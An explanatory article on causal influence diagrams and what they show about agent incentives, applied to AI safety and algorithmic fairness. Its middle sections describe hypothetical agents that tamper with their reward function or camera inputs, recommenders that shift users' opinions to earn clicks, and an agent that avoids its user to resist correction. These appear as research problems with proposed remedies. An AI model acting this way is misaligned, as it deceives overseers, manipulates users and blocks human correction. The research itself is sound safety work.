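# Causal influence diagrams in algorithmic fairness and mechanism design

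## How a causal influence diagram represents a decision

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent what a decision maker chooses, what it can observe, what it is rewarded for, and any other factors that connect these. Its arrows represent causal effects. An analyst can work out some of the decision maker's incentives from the arrows, without any numbers, including which observations could help it. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford have developed the theory since 2019, largely because they worried that AI systems might tamper with their own reward or manipulate their users. They have also applied the graphs to algorithmic fairness, which studies when automated decisions discriminate by traits such as race and gender, and to mechanism design, which studies how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a desired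 outcome.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in decision analysis in the early 1980s. Analysts used them to find out before an important decision whether more information was worth gathering, as Heckerman and Shachter (1994) describe in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used the diagrams to predict a decision maker's behavior rather than to advise it. They assumed that the agent decides optimally and asked what it would then have reason to observe and to influence.

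### The grade predictor

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an imaginary university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender.

Start with *race*. In this university's cohort, race affects which *high school* a student attends. The high school affects the quality of the student's *education*, and education affects the *grade* the student goes on to get at university. That gives four nodes in a row with an arrow from each to the next. *Gender* is a fifth node, and by assumption it has no effect on any of the four. The sixth node is the decision, the *predicted grade*. The seventh is the utility, *accuracy*, which depends on the grade and on the prediction. Most of the diagram fits on one line:

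race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

Two more arrows, not shown in that line, run into the predicted grade, one from high school and one from gender, because the model receives those two facts about each applicant. Arrows into a decision are called information links, and they show what information the decision maker has when it decides. Race has no such link, so the model does not receive it.

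A causal influence diagram (CID) is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every arrow has a direction and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each node represents a decision, a utility or an ordinary variable. In the 2021 definition, no arrows leave a utility node.

Leaving out an arrow is also a causal assumption. If gender affected which courses students took, and so their grades, the diagram would need an arrow to show it, and the analysis below would change. The direction of each arrow matters too. A diagram with the arrow between race and high school reversed could still reproduce every statistic in the cohort, but it would wrongly imply that changing a student's race could not affect which high school they attended. Older work on influence diagrams often required arrows to be causal only downstream of a decision, but Everitt and colleagues require this everywhere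 because some of their questions concern changes upstream.

### Functions, interventions and counterfactuals

Calculating quantities from a causal graph requires a structural causal model, a concept introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has endogenous variables, which are the nodes of the graph, and one exogenous variable for each node, which represents everything the graph leaves out that affects that node. Each node has a function that computes its value from its parents and its exogenous variable. The exogenous variables are independent of one another, and their probability distribution is the only source of randomness in the model. Their values therefore determine the value of every node.

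*Agent Incentives* gives no numbers for the grade predictor, so the numbers here are invented. Applicants are split equally between two racial groups. Four in five of the first group attend a strong high school, compared with one in five of the second, so half of all applicants attend strong schools. Of every ten students at either kind of school, eight get a good education if their school is strong and a poor one if it is weak. One would get a good education at either kind of school, and one would get a poor education at either. These three types of student are the values of the exogenous variable for education, which the graph does not show. A good education leads to a high grade and a poor one to a low grade.

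An intervention replaces one node's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(high school = strong). Intervening differs from observing the same value. Learning that an applicant went to a strong school raises the probability that the applicant belongs to the first group from 0.5 to 0.8. Sending every applicant to a strong school leaves that probability at 0.5, since schools do not cause race, but raises the share of high grades from 0.5 to 0.9.

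In 1995 David Heckerman and Ross Shachter objected that the meaning of an intervention in Pearl's account is sometimes unclear, as when the intervention is on someone's sex. They wanted the model to contain explicit decisions that represent the possible interventions. Their objection applies to race in the grade predictor, which the formalism treats like any other node even though no obvious operation corresponds to setting it.

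A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case. Take an applicant who went to a weak school and later got a low grade. Would the grade have been high if the school had been strong? Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in a post in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, set out the calculation in three steps:

1. Abduction: use the facts of the case to update the exogenous variables. Nine in ten students at weak schools get low grades, eight because they follow their school and one who would do poorly anywhere. So this applicant follows the school with probability 8/9.
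2. Intervention: set the high school to strong.
3. Prediction: compute the grade in the altered model. It is high with probability 8/9.

The counterfactual answer depends on the modeller's choice of functions as well as the data. Suppose a cruder model replaces the three types of student, so that education matches the school for nine students in ten and is the opposite for the tenth. Every observed frequency and the effect of every intervention stay the same. But an applicant with a weak school and a low grade must now be one of the nine whose education matches their school, so the counterfactual answer is certainly yes. The statistician A. P. Dawid complained in 2002 that modellers who use deterministic functions have to make arbitrary choices of this kind, and Hammond and colleagues concede that the right functions are often hard to determine in practice.

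### Why the decision has no function

Facts about schools and students determine how education depends on high school, but the university's training procedure has to find how the predicted grade depends on high school and gender. A model of the problem must therefore leave the second dependence unspecified. A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") does this because it consists of a CID, exogenous variables with their probabilities, and a function for every node except the decision. Dawid had proposed much the same model under another name.

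A policy supplies the missing rule for the decision, mapping the observations, and possibly some private randomness, to a choice. Once a policy is in place, the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meanings. Intervening on this model does not change the policy. For example, an intervention that changes an applicant's school does not retrain the predictor.

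An optimal policy maximises expected utility, summed over the utility nodes if the diagram has several. Accuracy is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With the invented numbers, the best policy predicts a high grade for applicants from strong schools and a low grade for the rest, and its average accuracy is 0.9. Without the information link from high school, no policy can average more than 0.5.

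That comparison is easy because the decision has no function of its own, so an analyst can add or remove an information link without changing the rest of the model. The difference between the two scores, here 0.4, is the value of information of high school, which is how much observing that variable before deciding increases attainable utility.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a single decision node is enough to represent a supervised learning system, such as the grade predictor, and also a reinforcement learner if one treats the choice of its whole policy as the decision.

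### d-separation

An observation is useful only if it carries information about the utility. D-separation tests whether it can, using only the graph. The test covers every path between two nodes, regardless of the direction of the arrows. Each intermediate node on a path forms a chain, a fork or a collider with its two neighbours.

In a **chain**, knowing the middle node closes the path between the two ends. Suppose a burglar sets off an alarm, and the alarm prompts the security company to phone. The call is evidence of a burglar, but it adds no further evidence for someone who already knows that the alarm went off.

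In a **fork**, the middle node affects the other two. Everitt, Fox and colleagues use the example of a man who waters his lawn, where the weather affects both the forecast and the greenness of the grass. The forecast is therefore evidence about the grass until one knows the actual weather, because knowing the middle node also closes a fork.

**Collider.** A small earthquake can set off the alarm too. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated, so the path between them is closed as long as nobody knows about the alarm. Once the alarm sounds, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, because the earthquake explains the noise. Here, knowing about the middle node, or about something further downstream such as the phone call, opens the path.

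A path is closed if any triple on it is closed. A set of known variables d-separates two nodes if it closes every path between them, and the nodes are then independent given that set in every model with that graph. If any path stays open, they are d-connected.

### Requisite observations and the minimal reduction

The test for whether an observation can be useful is now short. Write D for the decision, Pa for the set of its observations and U for the utility nodes that lie downstream of D. An observation X is nonrequisite if

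X ⊥ U | (Pa ∪ {D}) \ {X}

An observation X is nonrequisite if, given the decision and all the other observations, X is d-separated from every utility that the decision can affect. Otherwise X is requisite. The definition excludes utilities that the decision cannot affect, because information about them cannot help anyone choose.

For high school, the known variables are the predicted grade and gender. The path high school → education → grade → accuracy is open because it is a chain whose middle nodes are all unknown, so high school is requisite.

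For gender, the known variables are the predicted grade and high school. The path gender → predicted grade → accuracy is a chain whose middle variable is known, so it is closed. A less obvious path starts gender → predicted grade ← high school and continues through education and grade to accuracy. Its first triple is open because the predicted grade is a collider and is known. But high school is the middle of a fork on this path and is also known, which closes the path. No other path connects gender with accuracy, so gender is nonrequisite.

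A nonrequisite observation can still be informative. In an example from the 2019 paper, a system recommends how many calories a user should eat to get fit. It observes the user's step count and an estimate of walking distance that software computes from that count. The estimate correlates with physical activity, which determines the right recommendation, but it is nonrequisite because it adds no information beyond the step count. Gender in the grade predictor, by contrast, is nonrequisite because it has no bearing on grades.

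The exact list of known variables is easy to get wrong. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen published a criterion in 1999 that conditions on all the observations, including X, but not on the decision. Everitt and colleagues note that, taken literally, this criterion would imply that high school is useless to the grade predictor.

Removing the information links of all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. For the grade predictor, this removes only the arrow from gender to the predicted grade, which leaves gender with no arrows. The path from race to accuracy and the link from high school to the predicted grade both remain, so race can still influence the prediction through high school, and the predictor's fairness depends on this influence.

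Removing several nonrequisite links at once loses nothing, but this needs a proof, because two observations can each be superfluous given the other without both being superfluous. For example, an agent with two identical thermometers can ignore either one, but if it ignores both, it no longer knows the temperature. The graphical test counts both thermometers as requisite because both have open paths to the temperature, even though one would be enough in this particular model. More generally, d-separation has the intersection property, which means that if each of two observations is d-separated from the utility given the other and the rest, then the pair is d-separated from the utility given the rest. Everitt and colleagues apply this property to one observation after another to prove that there is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. In diagrams with several decisions,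 links have to be removed in rounds, because removing one can make another nonrequisite.

### What a graph can establish

High school passed the test, and with the invented numbers it was worth 0.4. Suppose instead that half of all students would get a good education at any high school and the other half would get a poor one at any high school. The arrow from high school to education may stay, since a function doesn't have to depend on all of its inputs. But high school now predicts nothing, and the best policy scores 0.5 with or without it.

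Both models have the same graph. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. The grade predictor's graph admits positive value of information for high school, although only the first model has it. The graph does not admit it for gender, so no choice of numbers could make gender useful. The graph alone can therefore rule out an incentive in every model that shares it, but cannot establish that a particular model has one. It also does not show the size of an incentive, so an observation worth 0.4 looks the same as one worth a millionth.

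A graphical criterion is sound if any incentive it rules out is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone. No better graphical criterion can then exist, because any incentive it does not rule out is present in some model with that graph.

The soundness of the requisite-observation test follows from d-separation. If X is d-separated from the utility given the decision and the other observations, then each possible decision has the same expected utility whatever value X takes. A decision that is best for one value of X is therefore best for all of them, so the agent can ignore X.

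Completeness is harder to prove, even though d-separation has its own completeness theorem. Whenever two nodes are d-connected, some probability distribution that fits the graph makes them dependent, but two obstacles prevent us from simply using that distribution.

An observation has value only if the best attainable utility falls when the observation is removed. It is not enough for utility to depend on the observation. Suppose the university counts correct predictions double in some years, and the predictor can see which year it is. The accuracy score then depends on the year, whatever the prediction. But seeing the year has no value, because the most likely grade is the best guess whether correct predictions count once or twice.

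The other obstacle is the decision node. The theorem about d-separation allows any distribution over all the nodes, including the decision. In an influence diagram, the modeller may choose the function of every node except the decision, which must be optimal. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a small example with two decisions, where the later decision observes the earlier one and both affect the utility. If the earlier decision were a coin flip, the later one might well need to observe it. But the agent can fix the earlier decision at its best value in advance and choose the later one to match without observing it, so the observation is worthless in every model, although it passes the test.

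The proof therefore requires, for any graph that passes, a model in which an optimal agent does worse without the observation. In the simplest case, an open path without colliders leads from a variable through the observation's neighbourhood to the utility. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which the variable is a fair coin, the nodes along the path copy it, and the agent's utility is 1 if its decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected utility is 1 with the observation and 0.5 without it.

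Paths with colliders need a construction that resembles a secret code. Take the path X ← S → O ← T → U, where the agent observes X and O. Let S and T be independent fair draws from +1 and −1. Let X copy S, let O be the product of S and T, and let the utility be the decision times T, so that the agent needs to know T. O alone shows only whether S and T have the same sign, so T is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. X alone shows only S, which is independent of T. But the product of X and O is T, since S times S is 1. The agent therefore gets a utility of 1 every time if it observes both, whereas without X its expected utility is 0, whatever it does. The same method works for longer paths, with each additional collider adding one factor to the product. Everitt and colleagues gave this construction in 2019, and the 2021 paper claims the first correct proof of completeness for diagrams with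 one decision. Two other groups reached the result independently in 2020.

van Merwijk and colleagues extended completeness to diagrams with several decisions, on the condition that the agent remembers enough of what mattered earlier, and only for observations that are not themselves past decisions. The exception is harder than the worthless observation above suggests, because a past decision can serve as a message. Carey and colleagues describe an agent that sees a coin at its first decision and sees only that first decision at its second, where it must name the coin. It can use the first decision to record the result, and then observing that decision is worth 0.5. Whether the best known criterion for such forgetful agents is complete was still an open question in 2024.

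## Incentives to control: reward tampering and recommender systems

Value of control is the counterpart of value of information, and measures what an agent would gain by setting a variable instead of observing it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define it by letting the agent choose the variable's function as well as its own policy. A variable X has positive value of control if

max E[U] < max E[U_g]

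Both maxima are over policies. The one on the right is also over functions g that could replace X's own function, where g may use only X's parents in the graph and X's exogenous variable.

With the invented numbers, the grade predictor's best policy is right nine times in ten. If the predictor could also give every applicant a good education, every grade would be high and its predictions would always be right, so control of education is worth 0.1. Giving everyone a poor education would work equally well, because the predictor is rewarded for accuracy, not for high grades. Control of high school is worth nothing in this example, since one student in ten would still get a grade that doesn't match their school, whichever school they attended.

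A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. The gender example illustrates why the criterion uses the minimal reduction. The full graph has the path gender → predicted grade → accuracy, so changing applicants' gender could alter the score of a predictor that used it. But an optimal predictor can ignore gender, and then changing it doesn't affect the score. The soundness proof generalises this argument by showing that, whatever function replaces X's, some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If X has no path to utility under that policy, the agent could have done just as well without the replacement.

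### What the decision can reach

The grade predictor would gain from controlling education, but its predictions don't affect anyone's schooling. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, raised this problem with the 2019 version of the theory. They noted that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it couldn't cause it. They wanted a concept restricted to variables that the agent's decision can affect.

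Their main safety example is a system that chooses a series of posts to show a user and receives a reward for clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They don't want the system to change the user's opinions so that clicks become easier to get, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned that such systems might do. Most of the diagram is again a single line:

original opinions → model of opinions → posts to show → influenced opinions → clicks

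The decision node is "posts to show" and the utility node is "clicks". One further arrow runs from "original opinions" to "influenced opinions", and another from "posts to show" to "clicks". The graph is its own minimal reduction, so every node except the decision can have positive value of control. That includes the user's original opinions and the system's model of them, although both precede the decision and so the system cannot affect them.

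*Counterfactual control incentives*, by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, criticises the fix that Carey and colleagues proposed for this system. The researcher who wrote *Counterfactual Planning* gave an example in a comment on their post. The system suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading about pandas changes the user's opinion of them, so the user then clicks on every further panda post. Showing pandas is therefore optimal, since five panda posts earn an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, while five cat posts earn about 0.97 (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125).

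To measure how much of that reward comes through the change of opinion, we can keep the panda posts but give the user the opinions they would have had after five cat posts, which are the same as their original opinions. Each panda post now gets a click with probability 0.4, and the expected total falls to about 0.66. The remaining 1.34 clicks come from the system's influence on opinions.

This calculation is a nested counterfactual. Write X_d for the value X would take if the decision were d, and U_{X_d} for the utility when X takes that value and everything else responds to the decision the agent actually makes. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for some set of observations and under every optimal policy, there is an alternative decision d for which

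E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path decision → X → utility, where each arrow may stand for several. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so replacing X with X_d makes no difference. To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues take a graph with such a path and let every node on the path copy the one before, with all other variables fixed at 0. The agent then chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but it would get 0 if X responded as though it had chosen 0. This graphical criterion needs no minimal reduction, because a path that starts at the only decision cannot return to it, so it contains no information links.

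In the recommender, influenced opinions and clicks lie on such a path, but the two earlier nodes do not. In the grade predictor, education is not on such a path either. Any node that meets this criterion also meets the one for value of control, and in that sense the new concept refines the old one. This holds for graphs but not for every individual model. In the copying model of the completeness proof, the agent already fully controls X through its decision, so setting X directly would add no value, yet the instrumental control incentive is present.

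### Rewarding predicted clicks

The system's posts affect opinions whatever its reward is, so Carey and colleagues change the reward. They replace actual clicks with the clicks a separately trained model predicts from the posts and the user's original opinions. Influenced opinions then have no path to the utility, and the graph no longer admits an instrumental control incentive on them. It still admits one on predicted clicks, so the system has reason to offer posts the user would like. In the panda example, the predicted total is 0.97 for cats and 0.66 for pandas, so the system shows cats. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* generalises the idea to objectives that leave out effects through any chosen variable.

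Everitt and colleagues require the click model to predict whether the *original* user would click, excluding the effect of opinions that earlier posts have changed. A model trained on ordinary browsing records would not meet this requirement, because it would learn that people who have just read about pandas click on posts about pandas. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered alone. The 2020 paper suggests assuming that posts are independent, or training on data in which each user sees only one post.

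The commenter who brought up pandas thought that independence was unrealistic. They thought using one post per user would work, but would leave far less data and probably produce a worse recommender. The redesign also does not prevent influence. The diagram still has an arrow from posts to influenced opinions, and if every available post changes people's minds, the system will change them whichever one it picks.

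### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the redesign can fail even to remove the incentive. In their example, a mobile game's AI chooses each new player's first opponent and is rewarded for what the player then spends. One way to raise spending, which they take from a patent, is to match the player against someone more skilled who carries an expensive item. The player loses, credits the opponent's win to the item, and buys one. The analogous redesign would reward the AI for what the player would have bought under their original ranking of the items.

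Suppose first that the opponent carries either a longsword or a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Both matches teach the player how to use a sword, but only the match against the flashy sword distorts the ranking. With the original ranking restored, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword either way. The redesign works in this case because the AI gains nothing by promoting the flashy sword.

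Now let the expensive item be a mace, again no better than the longsword. Watching a mace in use distorts the ranking and also teaches the player to fight with a mace. The redesigned reward depends on what a player with mace skills and an undistorted ranking would buy, and the AI never meets such a player. Two models fit everything it does see:

| Skill learned | Ranking | Seen by the AI? | Purchase if ranking decides | Purchase if skill decides |
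|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Original | Yes | Longsword | Longsword |
| Mace | Favours the mace | Yes | Mace | Mace |
| Mace | Original | No | Longsword | Mace |

If the AI learns that the outcome depends on skill, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its predictions, so it promotes the mace exactly as before. More data may not fix this. The data might include a few players with mace skills and an undistorted ranking, but they could be very unusual, such as an artist who never noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks. The AI would then choose everyone's opponents based on how these unusual players behave.

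The objection doesn't refute the theorem. An AI that predicts purchases from skill has a path from its choice of opponent through skill to its reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on skill and still admits none on the ranking. But the way to teach mace skills is to show the player a mace, which also distorts the ranking, so the behaviour remains even though the designers have removed the incentive they were worried about. Carey and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in their 2020 paper, noting that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

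The problem is easier to avoid in the recommender than in the game, provided the recommender's designers collect the right data. If the system shows each user only one post, the clicks come from people whose opinions it has not yet influenced, which is the data required for the redesigned reward. In the game, no choice of opponent provides such data, because a single match changes the player's skill and ranking together.

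In the comments, the researchers who had proposed the redesign agreed that an agent may still influence a variable that has no control incentive, as a side effect of pursuing something else. They replied that the concept captures whether controlling the variable can be a subgoal. They had already renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to mark the difference. The response was that "side effect" understates the danger, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The researchers granted that there might be subtleties in this point, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues later listed the issue among their topics for further research in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*.

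The *Counterfactual Planning* author proposed redrawing the game's diagram with skill as an explicit node connected to the ranking, then applying the redesign to both nodes. This removes the mace problem, but it also removes a harmless reason for choosing a good opponent. The AI can still raise spending in other ways, such as picking an opponent who will steal everything the player owns. Blocking these one at a time makes the AI steadily worse at selling, and the commenter noted that choosing opponents at random would be easier.

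### Tampering with the reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study agents that might interfere with the process that produces their reward. They suggest that a recommender may already do this if it influences its users' emotions to collect more likes when its task is to serve useful content. An agent could also tamper more directly with the reward function, the program that computes the reward. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

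They model the problem in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. Two other squares hold the reward values for a rock and a diamond, and each value switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its square. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and collect everything.

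In the diagram, the reward function at each time step has its own node. The designers want the agent to earn reward by moving objects, along the path action 1 → state 2 → reward 2. The graph also admits an incentive to tamper, because it contains a second path, action 1 → reward function 2 → reward 2. A particular model with this graph may still lack the incentive. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it.

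One remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. At each step, the agent scores possible futures with the reward function it has now, whatever function will be in force later. The arrow from reward function 2 to the reward disappears from the objective behind action 1. A longer path survives, though:

action 1 → reward function 2 → action 2 → state 3 → reward 3

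If its reward function changed, the agent would later act in ways that score lower under its current function. An agent that takes this into account will protect its current function. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, so the designers have replaced an agent that rewrites its reward with one that resists correction.

The agent can also cut the longer path by planning as though its present reward function would govern all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues call such agents "TI-ignoring" (TI stands for time inconsistency) because they ignore the possibility that they will later pursue something else. In the diagram of this objective, reward function 2 has no path to any reward, so the agent has no incentive to change or preserve it. In the grid, the agent ends up collecting diamonds without avoiding the user or altering the reward squares.

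The result rests on two assumptions, each of which corresponds to missing arrows in the diagram. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption can fail if others can inspect the agent, because it might rewrite its function to convince them that it would cooperate. Second, the reward must depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent will have later.

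As with the recommender, the agent plans in a hypothetical world but acts in the real one, where the user's changes do alter what it does next. It can still cause side effects. If a reward square lay on the shortest route to a diamond, a TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to walk around it. The agent also wouldn't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether that protection matters more than the user's ability to make corrections.

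### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also leave the reward function intact and give it false information. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In another version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds that a camera shows in the goal area, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It earns the most by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The path is action 1 → camera 2 → observation 2 → reward 2, where the camera node represents how the image relates to the scene. The agent has some reason to keep the view clear if it steers by the same camera, but not if the reward function uses a separate one.

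Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the raw image. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can still keep track of where the real diamonds are, and it must do so to predict what it will see once the lens is clear. However, the agent might alter the predictive model that produces its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues apply the same remedy as before and have the agent plan as though it will keep its current predictive model, which leaves no path from later versions of the model to the reward. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward without tampering with anything, by reaching belief states that the function interprets incorrectly.

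## Fairness as a question of what a predictor wants to know

Researchers applied these diagrams to fairness from the start. Everitt and colleagues introduced their graphical criteria in a February 2019 paper, which applied the criterion for observation to fairness, in a section on discrimination in university admissions. It applied the criterion for influence to question-answering systems, which might issue self-fulfilling prophecies. Their paper on reward tampering followed in August and used the same criteria. People had worried about reward tampering long before that, but had mostly studied it with philosophical arguments or with models made for one particular problem.

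The criterion for observation detects value of information, the difference between the utility an agent can attain with an observation and without it. A variable can have value of information even if the agent doesn't observe it. For instance, the grade predictor doesn't observe an applicant's education. With the invented numbers, observing it would raise the predictor's accuracy from 90% to 100%, so education has a value of information of 0.1. The only restriction is that the variable must not be downstream of the decision, because an agent can't observe the consequences of a choice before making it.

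The graphical test for an unobserved variable is to add an information link from it to the decision and check whether it is then a requisite observation. If it is, the graph admits positive value of information for that variable. Education passes this test, but race fails because its only path to the grade goes through high school, which the predictor already observes. Observing race as well would therefore not improve the predictions, even though race still influences them through high school.

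This matters for fairness because an agent that would gain from knowing something has a reason to infer it. The fitness system that recommends calories can't measure physical activity, so it estimates it from the step count. Similarly, a system might estimate an applicant's gender from other facts even if that sensitive attribute is deleted from its inputs.

### The Berkeley admissions case

In a 1975 paper, Peter Bickel and colleagues analyzed graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university had admitted a higher proportion of men than of women, but the difference arose because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Pearl later argued that the university was not discriminating, since gender influenced admission only through the applicant's choice of department.

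Everitt and colleagues point out that this argument assumes something about the university's purpose, namely that it used department choice to fit the right number of students into each department. A university could instead lower the admission rate in departments that women prefer in order to admit fewer women. They compare two imaginary universities, one with each purpose. Leaving out student performance, which both also care about, the diagrams are:

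- Balancing university: gender → department choice → places filled ← admission
- Biased university: department choice ← gender → gender balance ← admission

Both diagrams also have an information link from department choice to admission, and neither university sees gender. The causal path from gender to admission is therefore the same in both.

At the balancing university, the path from gender to the utility passes through department choice. The university knows the department, which closes the path, so gender has no value of information. At the biased university, gender has a direct arrow to the utility. Knowing the department doesn't close that path, so gender can have value of information.

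Little of this difference may be visible from outside. In an invented example, equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of all applicants choose physics and half English. Men make up 80% of applicants for physics and 20% for English. Physics has empty places and English is full, so the balancing university gains 1 for every physics student it admits and loses 1 for every English student. The biased university gains 1 for every man it admits and loses 1 for every woman.

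Without knowing applicants' gender, both universities do best by admitting all the physics applicants and none of the English applicants. The balancing university gets an average of 0.5 per applicant, and would still get 0.5 if it knew everyone's gender. The biased university gets 0.3, but if it knew everyone's gender, it would admit all the men and no women, and would get 0.5. Knowing gender is therefore worth 0 to the balancing university and 0.2 to the biased one, although they admit the same people without it.

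Other researchers had handled such cases by labelling causal paths as fair or unfair. With that method, an analyst who knows each university's purpose would label the same path fair at one and unfair at the other. The influence diagram includes the purpose, so the different verdicts follow from the model.

The drawback is that the analyst has to know what the decision maker is trying to achieve. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider may be unable to find this out, and that labelling the paths correctly is difficult for much the same reason. In the invented example, both universities would produce identical admissions records, so an outsider could not learn either university's aim from them. But the developers of a machine learning system choose its objective and inputs themselves, so the method suits them much better than someone investigating a university.

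The measure can also miss discrimination. Suppose that every man applies to physics and every woman to English. The biased university now admits all the men and no women without seeing anyone's gender. Learning gender would be worth nothing to it, because an applicant's choice of department already reveals their gender.

### Judging the utility function

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, deal with this problem by changing what the sensitive attribute is compared with. The definitions and numbers here follow their September 2026 revision. They also treat fairness as a property of the utility function, whereas most fairness criteria restrict the policy. They argue that ruling out some policies already changes the utility, in effect by giving the forbidden policies a utility of minus infinity. They prefer to change the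 utility openly and then optimise it without further restrictions.

Perfect proxies are one reason not to measure value of information relative to the system's actual inputs. Another is that a sensitive attribute can have a legitimate use. If schools give one group lower grades than its members' abilities deserve, a university that wants able students benefits from knowing who belongs to that group because it can then correct the grades, and few people would call its objective unfair.

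Jørgensen and colleagues therefore ask the modeller to name some *essential features*. These are features that would be legitimate grounds for the decision even if they turned out to be strongly correlated with the sensitive attribute. The decision maker doesn't have to be able to observe them. Write F for the essential features and S for the sensitive attribute. A utility function satisfies value-of-information fairness if

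max E[U] over policies that use F and S = max E[U] over policies that use F alone

A decision maker passes this test if knowing the essential features would leave it nothing to gain from learning the sensitive attribute. If ability is the essential feature, the university that corrects grades passes, because knowing an applicant's group would not help it once it knew their ability. The biased university fails, even when department choice reveals gender perfectly, because it would still want to know the gender of applicants whose ability it knew.

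The graphical test replaces all information links with links from the essential features. If these features then d-separate the sensitive attribute from the utility, the utility function is fair in this sense. A utility that depends only on the decision and the essential features always passes. Passing is sufficient but not necessary for fairness, because a modeller can choose a utility whose terms cancel the effect of the sensitive attribute even though the arrows remain. Jørgensen and colleagues use such cancellations to repair unfair utilities.

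### Repairing a biased performance score

In one example, a hospital hires medical staff to maximise a performance score, which it calculates after the first year from patients' recovery rates and evaluations by colleagues, who are biased in favour of one group. The recovery rate is the only essential feature.

In one version of the simulation, the score is 5 times the colleagues' evaluation plus 6 times the recovery rate, both in arbitrary units. The bias raises the favoured group's average evaluation by 3 and lowers the other group's by 3. The utility is unfair because even a hospital that knew an applicant's future recovery rate would gain from knowing the applicant's group, which helps predict the colleagues' evaluation.

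The simplest repair is to subtract 15 (5 × 3) from the score of everyone in the favoured group and add 15 to everyone else's. People with the same recovery rate then have the same expected score, whichever group they are in.

Many other utilities also pass, including one that gives every applicant the same score. To choose among them, Jørgensen and colleagues look for the fair utility closest to the original. They measure distance as the expected squared difference between the two utilities, under the policy that makes it largest. Among weighted sums of group, evaluation and recovery rate, the closest fair utility keeps the 15-point correction and the weight of 5 on evaluations, but raises the weight on recovery rates from 6 to 7.48. Their estimates of the weights from 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 observations each were, on average, very close to these values.

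The extra weight on recovery rates undoes much of the repair. In this simulation the favoured group also has better recovery rates, by 16 units on average. The parameters imply an average gap between the groups of 126 points under the original score, 96 after the simple correction, and about 120 under the closest fair utility. Recovery rates predict which group someone belongs to, so giving them more weight makes the new score resemble the old, biased one. The definition allows this because recovery rates are an essential feature. A hospital that wants to remove its colleagues' bias would probably do better with the simple correction.

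### Choosing the essential features

Another simulation shows that a repair can have a downside. A mathematics department admits half of 100,000 applicants, a third of whom belong to a disadvantaged minority, and wants as many admitted students as possible to graduate. It sees each applicant's group, test score and résumé score.

Jørgensen and colleagues first take graduation itself as the essential feature. The utility depends only on graduation and the admission decision, so it passes. Among applicants with the same test and résumé scores, minority applicants are more likely to graduate, and the best policy favours them. But if the department had no résumé scores, minority applicants would be less likely to graduate than others with the same test score, and the best policy would require a higher test score from them.

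Because that might seem unfair, Jørgensen and colleagues choose the test score as the essential feature instead. The same utility now fails, so they change it by deducting 0.07 of a graduate for each majority applicant admitted. They then let the department use all three pieces of information again.

| | Original utility | Modified utility |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
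| Minority applicants admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

About 2,000 places go to minority applicants who would otherwise have missed out, and 97 fewer students graduate in total. Across 100 repetitions, the average loss is 76 graduates.

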